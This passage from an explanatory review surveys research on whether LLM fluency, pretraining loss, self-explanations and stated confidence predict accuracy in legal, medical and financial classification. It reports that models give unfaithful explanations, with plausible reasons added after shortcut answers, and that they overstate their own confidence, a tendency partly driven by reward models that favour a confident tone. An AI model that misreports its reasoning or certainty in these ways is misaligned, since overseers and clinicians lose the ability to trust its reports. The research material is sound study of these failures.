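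Pooling answers from 15 models could hide a link within each model, so the researchers also calculated the correlation for each model separately. It averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.04 to 0.25. Scoring errors also weaken correlations. On individual answers, the correctness scores agreed only moderately (0.56) with a second automatic method that checked for specific legal points. If the relevance scores were equally noisy, the standard correction would raise the correlation from 0.08 to about 0.14, which is still too low to be useful.

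Relevance is only one part of fluency, since an answer can address the question in broken sentences. Manrique and colleagues conclude that a fluent answer is no more likely to be correct, but their data do not fully support this because they did not score how natural the text was. They did calculate readability from features such as sentence and word length. Models that wrote denser prose seemed to be more correct, but there was no clear link once the researchers allowed for answer length.

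Across the 15 models, higher relevance went with lower correctness (correlation −0.46), though with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.08). Answer length may also explain part of the pattern. Qwen2.5 72B wrote the shortest answers, averaging 72 words, and had the highest relevance. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the longest, averaging 150 words, and had the second-lowest relevance. Longer answers tended to score higher for correctness, probably because they had room for more of the facts in the experts' answers, while shorter answers had less room for irrelevant material.

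The benchmark also has 305 multiple-choice questions, which are closer to classification. Accuracy on these ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rank correlation between this accuracy and the models' average relevance, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.56, so someone choosing a model by how relevant its answers seemed would have tended to pick a worse classifier. Because the relevance scores come from different questions, the correlation only compares models and can't show whether a particular multiple-choice answer is right.

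The models' legal citations often looked right but were wrong. In answers to 350 of the free-text questions, 53.2% of the numbered laws and rulings the models cited were correct, 45.2% were real but did not support the claim, and 1.6% did not exist. Checking only that a cited law or ruling exists would catch very few of these errors.

### Content and accuracy in urology triage

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in August 2026. The researchers wrote 50 patient descriptions, half of them about patients who needed immediate emergency care, and submitted each one three times to each chatbot. Two urologists gave each of the 900 replies one of three labels: emergency department, routine outpatient visit or home observation. They also rated the content of each reply on up to eight scales from 1 to 5.

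AQ, a chatbot from an AI health service, had the highest average content score, at 4.15, significantly higher than each of the others. Qwen 3.8-MAX had the highest triage accuracy, at 94.0%, but its content score was among the bottom four and not distinguishable from the other three. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest accuracy, at 80.7%, but the best score on the scale for putting important information first and giving advice a patient could act on, which is probably the closest of the eight scales to a measure of good writing.

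These rankings are limited evidence of which models are more accurate. The six models' accuracies differed more than chance would explain (p = 0.003), but none of the 15 pairwise differences remained significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for multiple comparisons. The smallest corrected p-value was 0.058, for Qwen against Claude. The data therefore do not establish that Qwen is more accurate than AQ. With only six models, a rank correlation between content and accuracy would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test could miss a fairly strong link.

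The content score also depends partly on whether the label is right. One scale covers the timing and place of care, and another covers the explanation of why the patient did or did not need emergency care, so a wrong label should lower both. This overlap makes it more surprising that different models ranked first on content and on label accuracy, but it also means the score does not measure fluency. To help a nurse judge a single reply, researchers would need to compare the prose of right and wrong replies from the same model.

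Accuracy scores do not distinguish between types of mistakes. Of Claude's 29 wrong labels, 5 directed an emergency patient away from the emergency department, and the other 24 confused outpatient visits with home observation. Four of the six models never undertriaged an emergency in this test, but the urologists found dangerous errors, such as unsafe self-care instructions, in 3.1% of all replies.

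Models can also write accurate text that reads poorly. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports separate scores for fluency and for faithfulness to a set of supplied facts, both assigned by the model Kimi K3. When large models wrote in Upper Sorbian, a minority language in eastern Germany, they averaged 4.85 for faithfulness and 3.53 for fluency. The gap was 1.32 points, compared with 0.54 in English. This is weak evidence about triage, because putting supplied facts into sentences is easier than deciding on a diagnosis. But a reader who treated poor prose as a sign of error would reject many correct sentences in Upper Sorbian.

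### How well pretraining loss predicts accuracy

The strongest evidence for a link between language modelling and accuracy comes from comparisons of base models. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well 31 public models predicted recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They used bits per character, which is the sum of −log₂ P over all the tokens in a text, divided by its number of characters. Dividing by characters instead of tokens makes the models comparable. The correlation between bits per character and the average score on 12 benchmarks was −0.93, so models that predicted text better also scored better. For MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the correlation was −0.89.

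A link this strong could help someone choose between very different models, but it is less useful for a shortlist of similar ones. The average scores were typically about 3 points from the fitted line. If the predicted scores of the shortlisted models had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same scatter would weaken the correlation to about −0.54. The link also depends on using text that suits the task. It was significantly weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with how well models predicted general web pages, or knowledge scores with how well they predicted code. Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because these models scored higher than their text prediction would suggest and had probably seen test material during training.

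Bits per character measures how well a model predicts other people's text, so it gives little direct evidence of how well the model's own answers read. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found that perplexity was an unreliable measure of fluency even for text the models had written themselves. It can be low for repetitive text and high for fluent but complex text. The correlation between bits per character and benchmark scores probably reflects general ability, so it doesn't show that a particular well-written answer is likely to be right.

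Controlled training experiments support the link for average accuracy. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 million to 600 million parameters were trained on repeated or paraphrased text. With either method, their average accuracy on five benchmarks followed the same curve when plotted against their loss on new text. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as their pretraining data are the same. Buyers' comparisons usually don't meet this condition, because they involve models from different companies, which train on different data.

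Performance on a single task is much harder to predict from pretraining loss than average performance over many benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend with pretraining loss in only 39% of cases. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably between saved copies of a model, especially a small one. Some specialised models show no dependable link between loss and task performance. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that pretraining loss fell steadily as chemistry models grew, while their performance on practical tasks varied. Averaging over many benchmarks smooths out these differences, but a hospital that needs a triage classifier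 has to know how well a model performs on triage.

### Damaging one model in several ways

Compressed models allow a cleaner comparison because every version starts from the same model. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization) or setting many of them to zero (pruning). In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and measured each version's perplexity on encyclopedia text and its scores on ten financial tasks. The original model had a perplexity of 7.22 and average scores of 65.4 for classification and 62.7 for numerical questions. The classification average leaves out stock-movement prediction, where all versions were close to chance.

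| Method | Type | Perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | Quantization | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | Quantization | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | Quantization | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | Quantization | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | Pruning | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | Pruning | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Ranking the six methods by perplexity gave the right order for classification. This is evidence in perplexity's favour, since a random order would be correct only once in 720 times. For numerical questions, GPTQ was out of place because it had better perplexity than AWQ but lost more than three times as many points. On FinQA, a set of calculations from company reports, GPTQ scored 36.9 and AWQ 45.8. Even so, the rank correlation for numerical questions was about 0.83, because the quantized versions were easy to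 separate by perplexity from the heavily damaged pruned ones.

The correct order for classification holds for the average of five tasks, but results on individual tasks could differ sharply. On yes/no questions about gold-market headlines, the original model scored 67.9, SparseGPT 23.7 and Wanda 41.9, although Wanda's perplexity was nearly twice SparseGPT's. When the task was to label the sentiment of financial sentences, SparseGPT scored 77.7, only slightly below the original model's 79.0. A bank that planned to sort headlines would have to test models on that task directly.

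Severe damage did show in the text. The original models reached the 2,048-token limit on fewer than 4% of questions that required a written answer, compared with about 45% for the most damaged pruned version. Many of these outputs repeated themselves or wandered off without reaching an answer. GPTQ's numerical losses are harder to notice from the text, because a calculation with one wrong step can still be readable.

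### Whether an explanation shows how the model chose the label

Even if fluency doesn't predict accuracy, a clear explanation could help a reader check the label, provided it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what influenced the model's choice. A plausible explanation might instead give the reasons a person would expect. The studies below compare explanations with the models' behaviour. None rated how well the explanations were written, so they can show that a readable explanation is misleading but not whether better-written explanations mislead more often.

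AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on predicting bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences. They used SHAP, which replaces different combinations of input features, such as a company's debt, with typical values and records how the prediction changes. They used the results to determine whether a higher value of each feature raised the predicted probability, lowered it or had little effect, then asked each model which of the three it expected. The models' replies matched the measured effect for 25% to 57% of features on average, depending on the model and the prompt. Guessing would match 33%.

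Also asking for a short explanation raised average agreement for every model, by 1.6 to 8.3 percentage points. With only 47 features, that is a few extra matches per model. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to feature names, treating "profit" as positive whatever its actual effect. But they asked about each feature in general, without showing a case, so they did not test explanations of particular decisions. The models were also poor classifiers, with average AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, so their predictions may have had little consistent logic to explain.

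A clinician may prefer to ask what would have changed the label. If a model labels a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as high risk, its answer might be that the label would have been low risk at 110. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked such answers from seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. They used simplified data on income, house prices and heart disease, with so few features that they could collect each model's label for every possible combination and find exactly where the label changed.

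When asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. For houses predicted to cost less than $1.5 million, o3 often raised every feature to its maximum, which shows very little about where the boundary lies. When asked for the smallest such change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of suggestions that reversed the label fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest possible change in only about 15% of cases. A patient could be told that a small drop in blood pressure would move them to low risk when the same model would still class them as high risk after that drop.

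In medicine, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested explanations by removing the evidence they mentioned. Six models answered 150 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

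score = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts).

The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and higher means more faithful. If a model cites five concepts and removing each one separately changes its answer in three cases, the score is 0.6. Only 23.3% of all cited concepts changed the answer when removed. Correct answers scored 0.212 on average and incorrect answers 0.398, so the explanations of correct answers appeared less faithful. Scores were also lower when a model gave the same answer more consistently, with a correlation of −0.47. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible clinical reasons afterwards.

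A less worrying explanation is that the scores may reflect redundant evidence and the difficulty of the question. If a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical heart tracing and a raised blood marker for heart damage, removing any one of these still leaves enough evidence for a heart attack, so a model that used all three would score 0. On a hard question, a model may be so unsure that almost any edit changes its answer, which raises the score. The scores did rise with difficulty, and wrong answers are more common on hard questions. Bolla and colleagues list redundant evidence as a limitation.

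Another part of the same experiment suggests that unstable answers affect these results. When the researchers reworded the questions without removing anything, the answer changed in 22.5% of cases, averaged over the six models, compared with 23.3% when they removed a cited concept. The comparison is rough because rewording alters the whole question. MedGemma's answers changed more often after removal (23%) than after rewording (10%), which suggests that some of its cited concepts affected its answers. OpenBioLLM's answers changed less often after removal (28%) than after rewording (51%). *From Plausible to Actionable* similarly notes that a model can give different answers and explanations to identical inputs, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness.

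Tests of explanations should therefore allow for random variation, as the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) recommends. They can also look for useful information in an explanation instead of looking only for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes/no decisions in health, business and ethics. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw a case and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a real case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

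normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations that raise the observers' accuracy from 80% to 85% remove a quarter of the errors, which is a gain of 0.25. The measured gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about the model that a good writer could not infer from the case.

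This is the best evidence that explanations are informative, and it comes from newer models and actual decisions, unlike the questions about features in general. But the explanations still left most of the observers' errors uncorrected. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, and its explanation was that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

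A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong label. If a model wrongly treats all young patients with chest pain as low risk, an explanation that mentions their age will help an observer predict its answers, including its mistakes. A doctor who knows that young people can have heart attacks could use that explanation to catch the error, but only by judging the reason it gives rather than how well it is written.

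## Experiments on why language models are overconfident

A model can explain a wrong label clearly, so people often use its confidence to decide which labels to check. By 2023, developers had reported that large base models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made their calibration worse. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Calibration improved with size, as long as the model saw the lettered options before choosing. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

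They also tested a version with further training on human preferences. It looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives one option 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 0.68 and 0.11. The order of the options stays the same, so the preference training seems mainly to have exaggerated the differences between them.

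The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same pattern. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration on part of MMLU significantly worse, although both versions did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions. Calibration also varied greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on US medical licensing questions, answers to which the models assigned a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-3.5.

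### Separating post-training from the chat format

People normally use a post-trained model through a chat format, which marks whether text came from the user or the model. Earlier tests had used this format for post-trained models but not for base models, so either the training or the format could have caused the difference. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two by testing six open models on MMLU questions in three conditions: the base version with a plain prompt, the post-trained version with the same prompt, and the post-trained version with the chat format. They measured confidence as the token probability of the answer letters.

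| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE. Most of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the training, and removing the chat markers would not undo it. The effect on ECE ranged from 0.02 for the larger Llama model to 0.32 for the smaller Gemma. In all three families, post-training raised ECE more in the smaller model. The effect might therefore be smaller in today's largest models, but three pairs are very little evidence.

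The pattern is less clear for stated confidence. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and post-trained versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Post-training raised the ECE of token probabilities in all nine comparisons, but it lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six of them. The results for Llama-3.1-8B help to explain why:

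| Questions | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Stated confidence, base | Stated confidence, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% | 82.2% | 49.2% | 90.4% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 64.1% | 68.4% | 48.2% | 91.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 70.8% | 75.9% | 46.8% | 91.1% |

The base model's stated confidence was far below its accuracy, and post-training made the model overconfident. On the science questions, this overconfidence was much smaller than the base model's underconfidence, so ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. On MMLU, the overconfidence was large enough to make ECE worse. Post-training changed the level of stated confidence, but neither version's average confidence followed its accuracy from one question set to the next.

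Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models for their confidence directly, and the post-trained versions were worse calibrated in every comparison. They asked about all four options in turn, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen, which was usually right. Three quarters of the answers in the Sanz-Guerrero study were therefore wrong, so almost any general rise in confidence would make calibration worse. Wrong answers matter most for safety-critical labels, so a lower ECE on a mostly easy test provides little reassurance.

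*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions, across model sizes and with all three confidence-estimation methods tested. This is hard to reconcile with the other findings, including that of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found higher ECE after post-training in two models from the same family. Differences in prompts or questions could explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have tested this.

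### Confidence in a model's own answers

The chat format has a larger effect when the model is asked to judge an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with one of its four options as the answer. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The researchers then asked the model whether the answer was correct and measured its confidence in three ways: the token probability of "true", a percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

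Models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 when measured by percentages and 26.8 when measured by phrases. It reached 46 points for Qwen3 30B with phrases, but was under 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B with phrases or percentages. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. For GPT-5.2, the most recent model in the study, the differences on MMLU were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the same three measures.

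A model that just agreed with users would have given the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that when an answer appears in the model's own turn, the model responds as if it must have had good reason to give it. That inference would be partly sound in normal use, because models tend to write answers they assign high probability. In this test, however, the researchers inserted every option, including many the model would rarely have chosen, so the effect could be larger or smaller for answers a model chose itself. The percentage question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so position may not explain all of the difference.

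The finding leads to a simple remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be correct. This requires neither retraining nor access to token probabilities. On MMLU, presenting answers as the user's lowered ECE by an average of 0.098 for the probability of "true", 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases.

The models were still considerably overconfident after reframing. Since only one of the four options is right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also did not report AUROC. If reframing lowers confidence by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, it makes the figures more realistic but does not help a nurse choose which cases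 to recheck.

### How preference training could cause overconfidence

Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, with the same log loss that developers use for base models. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between replies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral 7B model: the base version, one with supervised fine-tuning only, and one with both stages. Only the last was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training causes the miscalibration, as the theory about log loss would predict, although the comparison covered only one family of models.

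The resulting miscalibration can be large on medical questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.252 on medical exam questions for a Llama-3.1-8B model that had been through both training stages.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the damage to preference collapse, which means that the model's preference for one reply over another becomes more extreme than people's. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the model might give A 95% of the probability that the two share. The loss that developers commonly use helps to explain how this happens. For a preferred reply with score r₁ and a rejected reply with score r₂, it is

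loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that people prefer the first reply, A, to the second, B. If the training data include ten votes on one pair, seven for A and three for B, the average loss is lowest at a difference of 0.85, where σ is 0.70 and matches the share of votes for A. But if the data include only one vote on each pair, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows in favor of the chosen reply. For a single vote for A, the loss falls from 0.36 at a difference of 0.85 to 0.05 at a difference of 3, where σ is 0.95. Conflicting votes on similar pairs and penalties for moving far from the original model can limit this growth, but a single vote can't show that the probability should be 70%.

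Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit then spreads to choices outside the preference data. When a model chooses between A, B, C and D, it puts nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it is right. Results from Proskurina and colleagues fit this account. They measured how evenly models spread probability over the options, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (even). On MMLU, post-training lowered this figure for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.430 to 0.131, while accuracy stayed at about 72%.

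The four models that Xiao and colleagues tested had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20 on a mixture of general, medical and science questions. These figures are probably not typical, because they chose models with poor calibration. They left out Meta's post-trained Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent. Preference training evidently can do much less harm to calibration in some cases, but their experiments do not show why.

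### Rewarding a confident tone

Preference collapse concerns token probabilities. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied why models also state high confidence. In one common form of preference training, developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies that sound sure, the language model can increase its score by sounding sure more often, without getting more answers right.

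Leng and colleagues tested for this bias by taking pairs of replies that people had already ranked and adding a random confidence score to each reply. High scores were between 7 and 10, and low scores between 0 and 3. When two copies of the same reply differed only in their score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply had a low score and the worse reply had a high one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than before.

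The evidence is mixed on whether this bias makes language models overconfident. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B against ordinary reward models, using prompts that did not ask for a confidence score, and tested both on six sets of questions. When the models answered directly, without written reasoning, this training raised Mistral's ECE on five sets, by less than 0.02 each time, and lowered Llama's on four. The Llama results do not support the paper's general claim that ordinary preference training makes stated confidence worse.

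The effect was clearer when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could reward high confidence directly. Compared with ordinary training, Llama's ECE for direct answers rose on five of the six sets, for example from 0.17 to 0.22 on CommonsenseQA. Its AUROC on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 0.65 to 0.50, no better than chance.

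Leng and colleagues then kept those prompts and replaced the reward model with one they had trained to prefer high confidence for good replies and low confidence for bad ones. ECE was lower on all six sets, falling from 0.22 to 0.12 on CommonsenseQA. Since only the reward model had changed, this is good evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence. But it does not explain all of the overconfidence. Before any preference training, Llama already had an ECE of 0.86 on mathematics problems that it had to answer without writing out its working, and it got only 12% of them right.

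### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

That result suggests that confidence does not fall when questions get harder. Michael and colleagues found this pattern in a study of 11 models, after registering their analysis plan in advance. The logic questions came from the US law school admission test and the reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy overall, but these averages combine overconfidence and underconfidence.

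| Model | Logic: accuracy | Logic: confidence | Reading: accuracy | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.0% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.4% | 89.5% | 91.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 71.4% | 98.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% | 97.7% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 92.7% |

GPT-4o was less confident on the reading questions, where it was nearly always right, than on the logic questions, where it was usually wrong. Difficulty depends on the model, so GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic questions, while GPT-o3 was underconfident by 15 points on the same questions. A hospital that tests a model on clear-cut cases might conclude that its confidence is too low, then find that it is far too high for patients with ambiguous symptoms. Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score would reduce the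 overconfidence on ambiguous cases but increase the underconfidence on clear-cut ones.

Models also differed greatly in confidence when they had to judge supplied answers, 52.1% of which were right. GPT-o3's average confidence was 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 95.7%. The prompt told the models that they had written these answers themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results suggest that this would raise confidence, so some of Claude's overconfidence could come from the prompt.

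Different question sets vary in subject and length as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which they could change the difficulty alone. The model learns an American's sex and the age the person has already reached. It then guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess g and a margin of r years, the researchers calculated the actual probability from official US life tables:

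p = Σ (chance of living to age i) × (chance of dying at age i, having reached it),

with i running from g − r to g + r. The margin sets most of the difficulty, and the model can see it in the question.

With a margin of 1 year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%; with a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% and 92.0%. Models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Their guesses were hardly any better, averaging 54.2% compared with 52.8%, so the advantage was almost entirely in the confidence figures.

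Part of that advantage may come from memorized life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check responses for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models. On responses without such signs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037, Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.071, and GPT-4o, a chat model, had 0.084. Reasoning may still help, but a fair test would compare the same model with and without it.

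### Does regression to the mean explain the pattern?

People show the same hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour an explanation from psychology in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. A person or model with imperfect information about the difficulty of a question should stay fairly close to its usual confidence. On hard questions that figure will be too high, and on easy ones too low. In its simplest form,

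confidence = average accuracy + b × (accuracy on these questions − average accuracy),

where b is between 0 and 1. If b is 1, confidence follows difficulty exactly. If b is 0, it never changes.

Regression can also create a hard-easy effect even when a model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose such a model answers 100 similar questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If a researcher then labels the 20 it missed as "hard", the model will appear overconfident by 80 percentage points on those and underconfident by 20 on the rest. LifeEval rules this out because it sets difficulty from life tables before any model answers.

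Random errors in the stated figures are not enough to explain this either. They would mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, although near zero they can push the average up because confidence cannot be negative. The 25-point gap at the 1-year margin suggests that the models systematically adjusted too little. Between the 1-year and 20-year margins, the actual probability rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46, so b was about 0.56.

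The formula also wrongly predicts that confidence is right on average and that overconfidence turns into underconfidence at the average accuracy. On LifeEval, average accuracy was about 53%, but average confidence was about 61%, and a straight line between the two margins crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 66%. Regression therefore explains the slope but leaves roughly 7 points of general overconfidence unexplained. This gap could arise because a model's usual questions are easier than these, as Michael and colleagues partly suggest, or because its training rewarded a confident tone. Their data cannot separate the two explanations.

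Individual models differ too much for one value of b to describe them. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty. A score of 0 means that confidence followed difficulty almost completely, and 1 means that it hardly responded. The scores were 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.60 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for Claude Haiku 3. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence was about 80% and barely changed with the difficulty of the question. "Noisy signal" describes that confidence poorly because it contains almost no signal.

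Llama-3.1-8B showed the same insensitivity. Its average stated confidence was 47% to 49% before post-training and 90% to 92% after it, regardless of its accuracy on the three sets of questions. In this model, at least, the insensitivity existed before post-training, which changed the stated confidence from too low to too high. Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence when a confident "harmless" or "not urgent" means that nobody looks at the case again.

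### Confidence before and during a task

Overconfidence can also affect whether a model takes on a case. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

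In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. The models could see their earlier results, yet every model still predicted, on average, that it would succeed more than half the time. Their choices were roughly rational given those predictions, so their bad decisions came from inaccurate probabilities. The rule for weighing misses against false alarms can also lead to bad decisions when the probabilities used in it are inaccurate.

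Some models, notably Claude Sonnet 3.5, earned more as they gained experience. Sonnet declined more tasks, though it got no better at telling which ones it could solve. A classifier that learned to abstain like this would make fewer mistakes by passing more cases to people, but it would be no better at choosing which cases to pass.

Models' predictions did not reliably become more accurate as they worked on a task. On longer software repairs, where models gave a new estimate after every step, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no better than the others, so the advantage of reasoning models on LifeEval may not carry over to other work.

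Newer models can still shift towards answering when they should abstain. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. A benchmark that counts only right answers would have ranked the newer model higher, which is the problem with right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues describe. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers train for what they measure and seldom measure calibration. Abstention rates alone do not show whether Mythos 5.1 is worse calibrated, which would require comparing its confidence with its accuracy on the questions it answered.

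## How written reasoning affects safety filters

A safety filter is a classifier that labels messages to or from a chatbot as safe or unsafe, so that the operator can block the unsafe ones. Many filters are language models, and some newer ones write out their reasoning before they give the label. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day and 1% of them are harmful. A filter with a false positive rate of 10% flags 10% of the harmless messages, so it blocks 99,000 of them a day, nearly ten times the number of harmful messages. At a rate of 1%, it blocks 9,900. Large services often need a rate of 1% or lower, so the important measure is how many harmful messages a filter catches at that limit.

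### Higher accuracy, lower recall

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, compared models' labels with and without written reasoning on two tasks. The models had to decide whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response was safe and, in hallucination detection, whether the documents supplied with a question supported the answer. The researchers tested five general models, three reasoning models and three models trained further for one of the tasks, all from 2024 or 2025. They trained one of the task-specific models, a safety filter based on Llama-3-8B, on about 128,000 examples that included written reasoning.

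To get a direct label, the researchers added the start of a reply to the prompt and read the rescaled token probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". In the reasoning condition, the model wrote its reasoning first, and then they added the same start of a reply. In a check on Qwen2.5-32B, the two labels together held more than 99% of the probability on average.

In the table, accuracy uses a threshold of 0.5, and recall is at a 1% false positive rate.

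| Model | Task | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
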